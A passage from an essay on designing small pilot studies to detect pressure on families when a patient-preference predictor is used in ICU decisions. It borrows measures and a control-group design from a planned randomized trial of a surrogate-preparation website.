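A pilot study with real incapacitated patients can't measure how often families give up a correct answer, because no one can confirm what the patient wanted. Researchers can still look for pressure on families. Earp and colleagues propose small early studies that would do this using both quantitative data and people's own accounts.

*Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* (Olszewski, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of 370 incapacitated, critically ill adults and their surrogates at seven US hospitals. Half will receive usual care. In the other half, surrogates will use a website that prepares them for scheduled family meetings and sends the doctors their questions and their account of the patient's values. The website makes no predictions, but many of the trial's measures would also suit a trial of a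 predictor. The table combines some of them with measures of deference.

| What to record | When | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each relative's private estimate and reasons | Before the prediction, after it, and after the meeting | Whether the prediction or the meeting changed their mind |
| Which of those reasons anyone mentioned aloud | During the meeting | Evidence and disagreement that went unspoken |
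| Minutes spent discussing the patient | During the meeting | Whether the prediction became a shortcut |
| Opt-outs, and the reasons for them | When staff offer the prediction | Whether families feel free to decline |
| Felt pressure to follow the prediction | The next day, in private | Deference that looked like agreement |
| Doubts about the decision, and conflict with clinicians | Days 2 and 7, as in the trial | Strain that the meeting concealed |
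| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | Six months, as in the trial | Lasting harm or relief |

Someone outside the care team should ask about pressure, because a daughter may not want to tell her father's doctor that she felt pushed. They should also ask only a few questions. *The Belief Update Gate* notes that people may tire of repeated questions and answer them carelessly, and this may be more likely in an intensive care unit.

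Olszewski and colleagues will also log which parts of the website each surrogate opens. A similar log would show whether anyone opened the father's original message before relying on it. Their trial allows up to four surrogates per patient, so a predictor study with the same design could follow relatives who disagree with each other.

A predictor study needs a more carefully designed comparison group than the trial by Olszewski and colleagues had. They acknowledge that any benefit in their trial might have come from extra contact with research staff, though they think this very unlikely. In a predictor study, the control families should have the same interviews and meeting, but no prediction. Otherwise the benefits of a well-run meeting could hide harm caused by the prediction.

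Survival should be one of the safety measures. Olszewski and colleagues designed their trial to be large enough to rule out a substantial increase in deaths within six months. If more patients died in the group with predictions, families might have been honouring more refusals or deferring to wrong predictions, and the researchers would have to check the recorded reasons to find out. Relatives' later distress is just as ambiguous, since a family can be at peace with a wrong prediction. The trial's sample size also allows for losing touch with a fifth of participants, and the most distressed relatives may be among them.

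A small pilot could detect pressure on families more easily than it could rule it out. If none of 30 families reported pressure, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. But if 10 of the 30 said privately that they had wanted to object and felt unable to, the hospital would have reason to stop and change how it presents predictions, even without knowing what any of those patients would have chosen.
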